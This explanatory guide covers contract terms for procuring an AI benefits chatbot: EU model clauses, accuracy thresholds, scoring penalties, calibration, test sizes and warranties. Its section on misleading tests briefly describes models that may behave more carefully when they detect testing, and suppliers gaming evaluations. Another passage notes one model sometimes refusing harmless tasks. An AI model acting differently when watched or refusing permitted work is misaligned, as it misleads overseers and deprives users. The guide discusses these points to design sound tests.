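A community of public buyers supported by the European Commission first published model clauses in September 2023. The current version, from February 2025, has two sets, one for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other AI. Buyers attach the clauses to a main contract as a schedule. A notice in the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) states that they are a working document, not an official position, and that buyers use them on their own responsibility. The accompanying commentary, quoted in the Oregon State Bar's *A resource map EU model clauses for AI procurement*, describes the clauses as "intended to apply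 until the AI Act is fully applicable". The postponement of full application has extended that period by more than a year.

Many of the high-risk clauses restate the Act's requirements, sometimes in the same words, as promises to the buyer. The Act requires the provider to declare accuracy, but the clauses bind whoever signs, so a reseller is responsible even if another firm built the system. The supplier must keep the system compliant from delivery until the contract ends. If it doesn't, the buyer can act without waiting for a regulator.

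At delivery the supplier hands over instructions for use, which closely follow Article 13 of the Act, and more detailed technical documentation. The documentation includes test reports signed and dated by the people responsible, accuracy figures for particular groups of people, and an explanation of why the metrics suit the system. It must also describe any ready-made model from another firm and the licence terms. The benefits agency would learn which developer's model its chatbot uses, and perhaps that the chatbot does worse on questions from self-employed people. But it would learn this only after choosing its supplier, so to compare bidders on accuracy it would have to request the same information in the solicitation, much as OMB allows US federal agencies to do with model cards and test scores.

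On transparency, Article 6 of the clauses requires the supplier to design the system so that the buyer can "interpret the system's output and use it appropriately". The supplier must also take the measures in Annex E, which the buyer has to write. For a chatbot, Annex E is the natural place to address uncertainty in the answers themselves. The agency could require the chatbot to link each answer to a passage in the policy manual, and to display a notice to the resident when it has not found one. Without an entry in Annex E, the supplier could satisfy Article 6 with a good handbook for the agency's staff.

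Article 8 requires the supplier to ensure that the system achieves an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and performs consistently. Annex H, on robustness and security, includes some general requirements, such as that the system be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. For accuracy levels and metrics, Article 8 refers to Annex G, which contains only an instruction to the buyer: "Describe here the required levels of accuracy."

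That instruction could make the contract stricter than the Act, because the Act requires the provider to declare a level, while Annex G is for a level the system must reach. The advantage disappears if the supplier fills in the annex with its own test results, because "The system scored 88% in internal testing" would remain true however badly the chatbot performed later. The instruction also mentions only levels, although Article 8 refers to metrics too, so a buyer could follow it by writing "95%" without specifying what the figure measures.

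Other provisions don't fill the gap. The supplier must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", but the clauses do not specify who defines them. The supplier also judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If Annex G is empty, the supplier could therefore choose the metric, run the test and approve the result.

The duty of corrective action has the same gap. A supplier that "has reason to consider" the system out of conformity must correct it immediately and inform the buyer, whether or not the buyer has complained. If the agency's staff check a sample and find that 12% of the answers are wrong, the supplier clearly has to act when Annex G requires 95% accuracy. But if the annex is empty, the supplier can reply that 88% is appropriate for a difficult subject and that even the best model in Vals AI's test met only about 77% of the criteria. The clause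 also sets no deadline in days and no consequence if the correction fails. The buyer has to put both in the main contract, which must also cover acceptance, payment and liability because the model clauses do not.

The high-risk set lets the buyer audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification, publish the conclusions, and set a deadline for repairs. A supplier that misses the deadline is in default. But the duty to repair arises when the supplier has not complied with its obligations under "this article", meaning the article on audits. A supplier that cooperated fully with the auditors and failed only on accuracy could argue that the duty doesn't apply. Changing "this article" to "these clauses" would remove the doubt.

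According to the Oregon State Bar's comparison, the lighter set keeps Article 8 and both its annexes, omitting only the cross-reference to the Act. It covers corrective action in a general compliance article and has no separate sections on conformity assessment or audits. An agency using the lighter set has the same blank to fill in for accuracy but fewer ways to check the result.

### The dispute over the empty annex

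After the 2025 update left Annex G blank, the procurement law scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells wrote in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that Article 8 "is but an empty shell". He found the official commentary on the article equally thin.

He had argued in 2023 that the blanks would favour suppliers. Buyers would fill them by citing technical standards, negotiating with the supplier, or inviting bidders to propose their own terms, and in each case the buyer would become a "rule-taker". He doubted that standards bodies would protect the public well, and thought that most buyers knew too little to negotiate on equal terms. The few with enough expertise would hardly need the template, while the others might attach the clauses and believe that they had dealt with the problem.

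Some of his criticism still holds. The EU says it postponed the Act because standards were late, so a buyer that wants to cite a standard in Annex G may not find one that fits. His criticism of the lighter set may be partly out of date. He wrote that the 2023 version had no default terms on corrective action or audits. The Oregon State Bar's table of the 2025 version lists terms on corrective action but still none on audits.

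Defenders of the template reply that no one could fix thresholds for every use. The Oregon State Bar's guide for lawyers who buy or sell AI warns that such clauses "cannot be a one-size-fits-all solution" and that even the lighter set may often be overkill. Its example is a system that drafts marketing material for a department that checks the drafts and takes responsibility for them. An error rate of 5% might do little harm there but could be intolerable in messages that tell people they owe the state money. If the Commission had printed "95%" in Annex G, many buyers would probably have left it there without asking whether it suited them.

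This is a good argument against a universal threshold, but Sanchez-Graells called instead for a library of developed options for each annex, from which buyers could choose. He would go further and have an independent authority approve public purchases of AI and certify the standards behind them. The disagreement is therefore about whether there is anything useful to specify about accuracy that doesn't depend on the particular use.

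### Filling in Article 8 for the benefits chatbot

The state agency is not subject to EU law, but it could borrow the clauses. Suppose it writes "95% accuracy" in Annex G and then tests the chatbot on 500 questions. The chatbot declines to answer 80 and answers 401 of the other 420 correctly. The supplier reports 95.5% accuracy because it counts only the answered questions, while the agency counts all 500 and gets 80.2%. Both calculations are consistent with the annex.

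The average may also hide a serious weakness. If 40 of the 420 answers were about overpayments and 12 of those were wrong, the chatbot's error rate was 30% on questions where a mistake could leave a household in debt and less than 2% on everything else.

A more useful entry for Annex G might be:

1. The agency tests the chatbot on 500 questions from its own call records, which the supplier has not seen. The agency's policy staff grade the answers against the manual in force that day.
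2. At least 95% of the answers that the chatbot gives are correct. An answer that would lead a resident to a wrong decision counts as wrong, even if most of it is accurate.
3. The chatbot answers at least 80% of the questions that the manual settles.
4. Accuracy is at least 90% on each topic in the agency's list, which includes overpayments and changes in income.
5. When the manual does not settle a question, the chatbot tells the resident so at least 90% of the time.

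The chatbot in the example would meet the overall figure for accuracy and fail on overpayments. The supplier would then have reason to consider the system out of conformity, which triggers the duty to correct it. (Whether 500 questions are enough to measure each topic is a separate problem of test design.)

For Annex H, the agency could require the chatbot to apply the same rule when a resident writes "food stamps" instead of "SNAP". If the search of the manual fails, the chatbot should report the failure instead of answering from memory. A tester can check both requirements in an afternoon, but can't check a requirement to be "as resilient as possible".

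Only the percentages and the list of topics are specific to this agency. Almost any chatbot that answers questions from a set of documents needs a test on unseen questions, a named grader, a definition of a wrong answer, separate results by topic and a limit on abstention. Sanchez-Graells is right that the template omits more than it has to, because the Commission could have offered these terms as options and left the numbers blank.

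He seems too pessimistic about buyers, though. He thought very few, if any, could fill in the annexes meaningfully, but this agency already has the call records, the manual and staff who know the rules. It might not think to count the questions the chatbot declines, and a better template would have included that count. Bargaining power is a harder problem because a supplier can refuse such terms or charge more for them. Such terms therefore belong in the solicitation.

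He also called the clauses' contribution marginal at best, which undervalues the parts that do not depend on an annex. Even if Annex G is empty, the supplier must give the agency signed test reports, which could show the agency what level to require when it renews the contract.

### What suppliers disclose in Australia, Britain and American cities

The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)* is a complete contract for Australian government buyers, with the terms on acceptance, payment and liability that the EU clauses lack. *DTA exploring AI use in tender evaluations* (Pollock, 2025) reported the template's release in October 2025 and noted that it builds on model clauses from earlier that year. The template has one set of AI terms for off-the-shelf products that the buyer adapts itself, and another, which the benefits chatbot would need, for products that the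 seller adapts or builds.

Australia's template addresses language model errors more explicitly than the EU clauses do. Its suggested wording requires the seller's testing to include "identifying hallucinations or model drift" (drift is a gradual change in how a model performs). An optional clause requires the seller to report every three months on its test methods and metrics, the result of each test case, how stable performance was, and the root causes of any failures. The buyer may publish these reports. The seller must also explain the logic behind an individual output if the buyer asks, and a drafting note suggests requiring details of "error rates, accuracy and reliability" as well.

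Another note suggests that a buyer could require prompts that remind users to think critically about outputs, or several outputs from which users pick the one they consider most accurate. Offering several outputs might help an experienced caseworker, but a resident who doesn't know how long benefits stay on the card has no way to choose between two answers.

The template also has an optional duty to notify the buyer immediately if the system is "producing incorrect or harmful AI Outputs". This suits ordinary software, where a wrong result usually indicates a fault. But a chatbot that met the 95% target on 10,000 answers a month could still give up to 500 wrong ones, and the seller would have to notify the agency of each. Another optional clause requires the seller to stop the system immediately in the same circumstances, unless stopping it would do greater and irreversible harm. If an agency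 selected both clauses without editing them, the seller would have to switch the chatbot off at its first mistake unless that exception applied. The agency could avoid this by limiting both duties to errors of a stated seriousness, or to an error rate above the agreed level. When the earlier model clauses came out, the law firm Mallesons warned agencies in *The DTA's model AI clauses* not to copy them into contracts without thinking about how they would apply.

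The Australian template does not set a threshold either. The buyer writes the acceptance criteria, and the seller must test to a government technical standard and "best industry practice". In *More model contractual AI clauses*, Sanchez-Graells raised a similar objection to clauses from the Society for Computers and Law, a British association. Most of the important duties in those clauses depend on "Good Industry Practice", a phrase he thought needed more explanation. This standard is especially weak on accuracy, because a supplier can follow good practice in testing a chatbot and still deliver one with a high error rate.

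British government guidance relies more on questions to bidders than on standard clauses. The UK government's 2020 *Guidelines for AI procurement* advise officials on planning a purchase and tell them to use their commercial judgement and seek legal advice. An older list of screening questions, *Data ethics requirements RM6200 artificial intelligence suppliers*, has suppliers describe how they ensured their data was sufficient in "quantity, accuracy and relevance". A supplier could answer that question fully without revealing how often its system is wrong.

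In Britain, the stronger duty falls on the buyer. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central government departments must publish a record of algorithmic tools that deal directly with the public, and the record has an entry for the model's performance. A department that buys a chatbot therefore needs performance figures from its supplier and should require them in the contract. Publication would also let residents and journalists see the figures. In the EU, the supplier and the agency might keep such figures to themselves if the system is not high-risk.

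In the United States, the GovAI Coalition, a network of mostly local governments that the city of San José helped start in 2023, offers a fact sheet for vendors to complete. The form has entries for test data, performance metrics, and the conditions in which the system performs well or poorly. The entry on poor conditions is the most useful for the benefits agency, since a vendor might disclose there that its chatbot performs poorly on questions about overpayments. It is also the easiest to answer vaguely, because a vendor could write "Performance may vary with complex queries" and give the agency nothing to act on.

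| Instrument | What the supplier discloses about errors | When | What the buyer must do to make it binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU model clauses, high-risk set | Expected accuracy and metrics, circumstances that affect them, signed test reports | At delivery, with updates after substantial modifications | Attach the clauses and write the required levels in Annex G |
| Australian template | Results of each test case, causes of failures, incorrect outputs | Every three months, and immediately for incorrect outputs | Select the optional clauses and write the acceptance criteria |
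| British guidance | Answers to the questions that the buyer chooses | Mainly before award | Put the answers into the contract |
| GovAI Coalition fact sheet | Performance metrics, and conditions in which the system performs well or poorly | Usually before award | Attach the completed sheet to the contract |

Because suppliers provide this information at different stages, the benefits agency could combine the instruments. It could collect fact sheets from all bidders, copy the winner's figures into Annex G as required levels, and add the Australian quarterly report to check whether the chatbot still meets them. If a bidder advertised 95% accuracy on its fact sheet but refused to accept 95% in the annex, the agency would have good reason to doubt the figure while it could still choose another supplier.

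## Turning accuracy and uncertainty into terms that can be tested

Suppose the benefits agency requires 87% accuracy and tests two chatbots on the same 1,000 questions. System A answers all of them and gets 880 right. System B declines 100 and gets 855 of the other 900 right. A passes with 88% and B fails with 85.5%, although A gave 120 wrong answers and B gave 45.

### Why a bare accuracy threshold rewards guessing

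On net, A's 100 extra answers added 25 right answers and 75 wrong ones. Under an accuracy threshold, the 25 right answers raise A's score but the 75 wrong ones don't lower it, because a wrong answer scores the same as a declined question. The agency can distinguish wrong answers from declined questions by giving one point for a right answer, zero for declining, and deducting points for a wrong answer.

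| Points lost per wrong answer | System A | System B | A chatbot that declines everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 880 | 855 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 840 | 840 | 0 |
| 1 | 760 | 810 | 0 |
| 3 | 520 | 720 | 0 |
| 9 | −200 | 450 | 0 |

B scores higher than A whenever the penalty exceeds a third of a point. With a penalty of 9, the agency would do better with a chatbot that never answered than with A.

The penalty for wrong answers also determines when a chatbot should guess. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *L*, and the chatbot has a probability *q* of being right, answering earns *q* − *L*(1 − *q*) on average, while declining earns 0. Answering therefore scores better than declining only when *q* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). A penalty of 3 suits an agency that wants an answer only if it is at least 75% likely to be right. For questions about overpayments, the agency might prefer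 90%, which means a penalty of 9.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the same flaw in scoring helps to explain why models make things up. The errors begin in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text but cannot learn a pattern for isolated facts such as a stranger's birthday. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after this stage. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know". But developers choose between versions of a model partly by their scores on public tests, and nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", so guessing could raise a model's score but never lower it.

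Kalai, Nachum and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that the model can factor it in when deciding whether to answer. The 2025 paper prints the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3, which matters to anyone copying its figures into a contract. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version published in *Nature*, tested the proposal on four leading models with 4,326 short factual questions. It also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answered twice and declined if its answers disagreed. Without a stated penalty, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With one point off for each error, the safeguard raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28.

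When the questions did state penalties of 3 or 9, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. Telling a model the penalty for a mistake made it more cautious, but not nearly cautious enough.

Later work mostly accepts the argument about incentives but disputes what follows from it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that tests reward guessing, but argues that fundamental limits guarantee some hallucination whatever the incentives. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of its 2025 paper, says that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain, although accuracy will never reach 100%. The dispute matters in negotiations because sellers told GSA that hallucination is inherent in the technology. If OpenAI is right, a supplier can still meet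 a limit on wrong answers by having its chatbot decline more often, so the main thing to negotiate is how many questions it may decline.

That depends on whether a model can learn to decline the right questions. In an earlier attempt to train one model to follow different accuracy targets, the model behaved the same whatever the target. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced this to a step in the training method. The method compared several attempts at a question and divided the differences in reward by their spread. When the attempts had only two kinds of outcome, the division cancelled out the size of the penalty, so a mistake counted no more under a strict target than under a lax one. After they removed the step and adjusted the rewards, a small model did respond to the target. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the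 share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%.

The incentive therefore works, but the model still fell nine points short of the 90% target. A supplier that writes "answer only if you are 90% sure" into the chatbot's instructions has not shown that 90% of the answers will be right, so the agency has to measure their accuracy.

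### Putting a number on calibration

A chatbot can attach a confidence figure to each answer instead of declining to answer, and a contract can include a test of whether those figures are accurate. The supplier can have the chatbot record the figures for the agency without showing them to residents.

The usual measure is *expected calibration error*. The tester sorts answers into groups, called bins, by stated confidence. In each bin the tester takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy, then averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

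ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Suppose the chatbot gives 200 answers at 90% confidence, of which 150 are right, and 300 answers at 60% confidence, of which 180 are right. The first bin is 75% accurate, so its gap is 0.15. The second is 60% accurate, so it has no gap. The expected calibration error is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.06.

One in four of the answers that the chatbot rated "90% sure" was wrong, even though the overall figure was only 0.06. People are least likely to check those answers, so the agency might set a separate limit on the gap in the top bin.

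The contract should also specify the confidence bins, because the measured calibration error depends on them. If a chatbot gets 72 of 100 answers right at 82% confidence and 98 of 100 right at 88% confidence, the calibration error is 0.10 when the two groups are in separate bins, but 0 when they share a bin for 80% to 90%, because the two errors cancel. Bins with very few answers overstate the error. With ten answers in each bin, a perfectly calibrated chatbot that is right 80% of the time would still show an error of about 0.10 by chance.

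The *Brier score*, which needs no bins, is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a model gets its best expected score by reporting its actual estimate of the probability that it is right. The 500 answers above score 0.228. A chatbot that said "66%" every time, which is the overall accuracy, would score 0.224. It would also have a calibration error of 0, but its confidence figures would not help users decide which answers to check. The real chatbot scores slightly worse because overconfidence in the top bin outweighs the benefit of giving different answers different confidence levels. If the supplier relabelled the 90% answers as 75%, the score would improve to 0.219. A clause that uses the Brier score should therefore require the chatbot to score better than this constant-confidence baseline,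 as well as meet a fixed threshold.

The agency can use the chatbot's confidence to decide which questions go to staff. If it sent staff every question the chatbot answered with 60% confidence, the chatbot would answer only 40% of questions, and its error rate would fall from 34% to 25%. That is a small improvement for sending staff three fifths of the questions. If the chatbot's confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, sending staff the same number of questions would reduce the error rate more. Bidders can report this trade-off by giving the error rate when the chatbot answers all questions, the 90% it is most confident about, the 80%, and so on. The contract can then set a maximum error rate and a minimum share of questions answered.

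### Whether stated confidence tracks correctness

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 reached different conclusions about how far buyers can trust these figures, largely because they used different tasks. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions three times and asked for a probability with each answer. Some questions were about details that only someone present could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. A model that guessed at random among four options and said "25%" would have a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). The two best models scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 did worse than the random guesser, and the worst scored 0.367. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, though the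 difference at the top was tiny.

Results are worse on harder tasks. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13 for the three best models on a proof task, while some others were usually off by 70 to 90 percentage points. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that, for all the leading models it tested except OpenAI's, accuracy on competition mathematics hardly varied with stated confidence. Extra training made stated confidence track accuracy in another company's model, so developers can fix this problem.

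For *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and estimate its chances on each. Its average estimate on the 87 usable problems was 62%, but it solved only nine, or 10%. It did do better on the problems it was more confident about, solving 4 of the 17 it rated at 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70. A research mathematician could therefore use the estimates to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict success. Questions about SNAP are much easier than open conjectures, so a model answering them probably wouldn't be overconfident by the same amount, but its estimates might still be useful for ranking answers and unreliable as probabilities.

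Models that state the same confidence can also differ widely in accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports the results of a chart-reading quiz given to six models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%. Anthropic's Fable 5 was also right 97% of the time, with an average confidence of only 89%. A contract that required "high-confidence answers" would therefore favour Gemini 3.1 Pro over the more accurate Fable 5.

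Sánchez's main test can inform how the agency designs its own. Six models answered questions about a collection of financial documents, first with only the relevant files and then with the whole collection. Accuracy was 4 to 18 percentage points lower with the whole collection. The test had only 41 questions, and Sánchez found that some conclusions depended on how the answers were graded. Even so, a supplier that demonstrates its chatbot on a few chosen pages of the policy manual is giving it an easier task than residents will.

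None of these experiments used benefits questions, and a model's calibration on one task is weak evidence of its calibration on another. The agency should ask for calibration results on its own questions and give little weight to a published score.

### Whether people rely less on answers that express doubt

Disclosure is meant to help readers of the answer, but the evidence that it does is weaker than one might expect. Several experiments, unlike the one with caseworkers, have tested warnings directly.

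*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a randomised online experiment in which 400 people used AI advice to solve logic problems from a law school admission test and estimate quantities in images. The researchers compared a standing disclaimer, highlighting of words for which the model's uncertainty was high, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some set-ups, but they generally did not make people better at following good advice and rejecting bad advice. In some conditions, people became more confident after relying on the AI badly.

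The form of the warning also matters, and some forms have unwanted effects. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, a large experiment from 2026, compared several ways to display uncertainty. Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more often. A single mark on the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. Marking the relationships stated in an answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they relied on the marks instead of checking.

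The review of AI advisors also summarises a preregistered experiment in which links to sources worked better than warnings. Explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources were associated with less overreliance. For the benefits chatbot, requiring a link to the relevant page of the manual therefore looks safer than requiring highlighted words.

People in these experiments solved puzzles for a researcher and had no benefits at stake. A resident who could lose money might read warnings more carefully, or might be too rushed to read them. A buyer can find out cheaply by showing 50 residents a mix of right and wrong answers, with and without the proposed warning, and counting how many would act on the wrong ones. A test this small would probably miss a small effect, but a warning with only a small effect would add little to a contract.

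The agency can also have the chatbot pass the questions with the least certain answers to a caseworker, so residents don't have to judge what a warning means.

### How many questions a test needs

GAO notes that a test set should be representative and large enough to yield statistically relevant results. The size needed depends on the promise being tested.

If a chatbot makes no errors on 60 questions, the agency can conclude with 95% confidence only that its true error rate is below about 5%. A chatbot with a true error rate of 5% would get through all 60 without a mistake about one time in twenty, since 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05. When a test finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of questions gives the approximate upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence.

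If a system gets 25 of 500 questions wrong, its measured error rate is 5%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 7%. A contract that sets only "an error rate of no more than 5%" doesn't specify whether the buyer or the supplier bears the risk when the test can't show which side of 5% the true rate is on. The contract could settle this in at least three ways, which give very different pass marks.

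| Rule in the contract | Most errors allowed in 500 answers | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The test must show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below 5% | 16 | A chatbot with a true rate of 4% fails nearly four times in five |
| The measured rate must not exceed 5% | 25 | A chatbot with a true rate of exactly 5% passes slightly more than half the time |
| The supplier fails only if the test shows, at 95% confidence, that the rate is above 5% | 33 | A chatbot with a true rate of 7% passes about two times in five |

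The first rule protects residents, and a careful supplier will raise its price to cover the risk of failing. Testing with more questions makes the rule fairer. With 2,000 answers, the pass mark rises to 83 errors, or just over 4%, and the chatbot with a true error rate of 4% passes about two times in three.

Measuring accuracy by topic takes far more questions than most buyers would guess. If the test includes 40 questions about overpayments and the chatbot gets 4 wrong, its true error rate on that topic could be anywhere from 4% to 23%. To show at 95% confidence that the rate is below 10%, the chatbot would have to get all 40 right. The agency could give its most dangerous topics a larger share of the test than they have among residents' questions, then weight the results to calculate the overall rate.

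These calculations assume that the questions are independent. Asking 100 questions five times each gives less assurance than asking 500 different ones, because a chatbot that gets a rule wrong once will tend to get it wrong every time.

### One try or several

This can also make a single-try score hard to interpret. A 5% error rate could mean that the chatbot always gets the same 5% of questions wrong, or that it gets every question wrong one time in twenty. The supplier can find and correct the faulty topics in the first case, but in the second, neither the agency nor the supplier can tell which questions the chatbot will answer correctly.

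Kelly and colleagues designed *Humanity's First Exam* to measure consistency separately from single-try accuracy. They gave a model each task six times and calculated the chance that four of those attempts, picked at random, would all be right. A model that was right on five of six attempts has a single-try score of 83%, but its consistency score is 33%, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four exclude the wrong attempt. The strictest score requires four right attempts on all four versions of a task.

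| Model | Right on a single try | Right on four tries at all four versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

On a single try, Opus 5.5 is less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra. On the strictest score it is 29 points behind, partly because it sometimes refused harmless tasks. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from tasks that a model always failed and half from tasks that it sometimes got right. The nine best models reached 83% to 97% on the strictest score for text-only tasks, which are closer to a benefits chatbot's work than the image tasks are.

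Requiring sixteen right answers in a row is a harsh standard, because one wrong answer fails the whole set. The agency might want a lighter version, in which its staff reword 100 of the test questions in three other ways and count how many the chatbot never gets wrong. In most of the sets that a leading model failed in the exam, it failed on only one version of the question, so testing only one wording per question would miss many of the weak spots.

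### How a test can mislead

A supplier that knows the test questions can train its model on them or add the answers to the chatbot's instructions. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because engineers naturally fix the failures they can see. The White House memorandum *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (OMB, 2025), known as M-25-22, addresses this problem. It covers most federal purchases of AI from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025. When a federal agency runs an independent evaluation, it must use data it has defined itself, which "should not be accessible to the vendor" and should resemble what the system will meet in use as closely as possible. The supplier must give the agency enough access and time for the evaluation.

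That advice is hard to follow fully with a hosted chatbot, because any question the agency types in ends up in the supplier's logs. It helps that the memorandum also tells agencies to have contracts permanently prohibit the use of their non-public inputs to train commercial AI without consent. The agency should make clear that the ban covers test questions, and it should write new questions for each round. Kelly and colleagues likewise kept most of their exam private, publishing only about a fifth of it.

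A contract has to count warnings on right answers as well as wrong ones, or a supplier can score well by hedging almost everything. Suppose the chatbot adds "please confirm this with your county office" to 95% of its wrong answers and 94% of its right ones. The supplier can truthfully report that it flagged nearly all of its errors, but the warning barely helps residents tell which answers are wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the cases they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues did not label the correct answers, so these figures don't show whether the models hedged more when they were wrong.

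The answer key may be wrong too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and found that 16 of the reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible. Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 of 251 sets of tasks after checking them for ambiguity, wrong answers and similar faults. Benefits rules are easier to look up than physics, but the manual has exceptions that staff misremember. In a 500-question test with a 5% error limit, ten mistakes in the key could use up 10 of the supplier's 25 permitted errors. The parties need a way to challenge the key, and should apply any correction whether it helps or hurts the supplier.

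Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and answer more carefully than it does for residents. Hundreds of neatly worded questions arriving in one afternoon don't look like ordinary traffic. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a mistake in the question, but they acknowledge that real users rarely specify how sure they want a model to be, so this could also give the test away. The agency can still use the penalty in scoring, but it should leave it out of the question unless the chatbot's everyday instructions contain it as well. The agency can also copy residents' wording, including spelling mistakes, and send the questions through the public website over several weeks. Afterwards it can grade a random sample of real conversations. If the error rate there is clearly higher than in the test, the test was too easy or the chatbot behaved differently when tested.

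### A sample clause

The following invented clause develops the earlier entry for Annex G, the accuracy annex under Article 8 of the EU model clauses.

1. *Task set.* The agency draws 1,000 questions that the policy manual settles, at random, from the last six months of its call records. It adds 200 questions that the manual does not settle. The supplier does not see any of them before the test and does not use them for training or configuration afterwards.
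2. *System.* The agency tests the chatbot through the public website, with the same model, instructions and documents that residents use.
3. *Scorer.* Two members of the agency's policy staff grade each answer separately against the manual in force that day. A third decides if they disagree. Either party may challenge a reference answer within ten working days, and a benefits lawyer whom both parties have chosen in advance decides the challenge.
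4. *Metric.* The error rate is the number of wrong answers to the 1,000 settled questions divided by the number of those questions that the chatbot answered. An answer that states a wrong rule counts as wrong even if it carries a warning. The chatbot declines a question only if it states no rule and tells the resident where to get help.
5. *Threshold and confidence level.* The test must show at 95% confidence (one-sided, exact binomial method) that the error rate is below 5%.
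6. *Coverage.* The chatbot answers at least 800 of the 1,000 settled questions.
7. *Warnings.* The chatbot attaches a warning to no more than 10% of its correct answers.
8. *Unsettled questions.* The chatbot tells the resident that the manual does not settle the matter in at least 188 of the 200 cases.
9. *Consistency.* The agency puts 100 of the settled questions in three further wordings. For at least 85 of them, the chatbot gives no wrong answer to any of the four versions.

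If the chatbot answers 800 questions, it passes item 5 with up to 29 wrong answers. System B, with 45 wrong out of 900, would fail, although its measured error rate is exactly 5%. An agency that would accept B should raise the limit to 7%, which B would meet, and keep the confidence level. If it lowered the confidence level instead, it would be paying for a test that can't distinguish B from a worse system.

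Item 8 measures the federal duty to acknowledge uncertainty. It sets the threshold at 188 out of 200 because that is the minimum needed to show, at 95% confidence, that the chatbot acknowledges uncertainty more than 90% of the time. The clause does not require stated probabilities, because many suppliers' chatbots do not produce them. If a chatbot does, the agency could add a limit on the calibration gap in the top bin.

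Such a test is expensive because it produces 1,500 answers, and at three minutes each, two graders would need a combined 150 hours. A language model could do the first round of grading, as in *Humanity's First Exam*, where a second model judged that only 3% of the answers marked wrong might have been right. That check did not look for wrong answers marked right, the errors that would hurt residents, so the agency's staff would still have to read a sample of the answers marked right. OMB also lets a federal agency leave the testing to the vendor if the agency monitors the work closely and gets results detailed enough to verify or reproduce, where practicable. A small agency may have to rely on the vendor, but it can at least write the questions itself and send them on the day of the test.

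## Warranties and what vendors disclaim

A test shows how the chatbot performed when it was tested. If it passes in March and misleads a resident in June, the agency needs a promise from the vendor that covers June. A warranty is a promise about the thing sold that the buyer can enforce. An *express* warranty comes from the seller's words or conduct, such as an error rate stated in the contract. The law adds an *implied* warranty to the sale unless the parties exclude it with a contract term called a *disclaimer*.

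### Four promises and one false answer

Suppose the agency is in Missouri and the chatbot misstates the state's 274-day rule on expiring benefits. It tells a resident that $300 left over from the spring won't expire as long as they use the card now and then, and the resident loses most of the money.

| Promise | Example wording | Does the false answer break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Fewer than 5% of answers will be wrong | Not by itself, but it counts towards the 5% |
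| Conformity to documentation | The chatbot will work as its documentation describes | Only if the documentation describes something that the chatbot failed to do, such as linking each answer to the manual |
| Careful process | The vendor checks every release against the manual | Only if the vendor skipped the check |
| Reasonable skill | The vendor will set up the chatbot with reasonable skill and care | Only if a competent vendor would have prevented the error |

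None of these promises automatically makes a single wrong answer a breach, but a narrower outcome warranty could. The agency might list twenty rules that residents most need to get right and require the chatbot to answer questions about them correctly every time. The vendor could meet that requirement by having the chatbot show text written by agency staff instead of generating an answer. The chatbot would still have to recognise every question about those rules, so the vendor might offer the guarantee only for residents who pick the topic from a menu.

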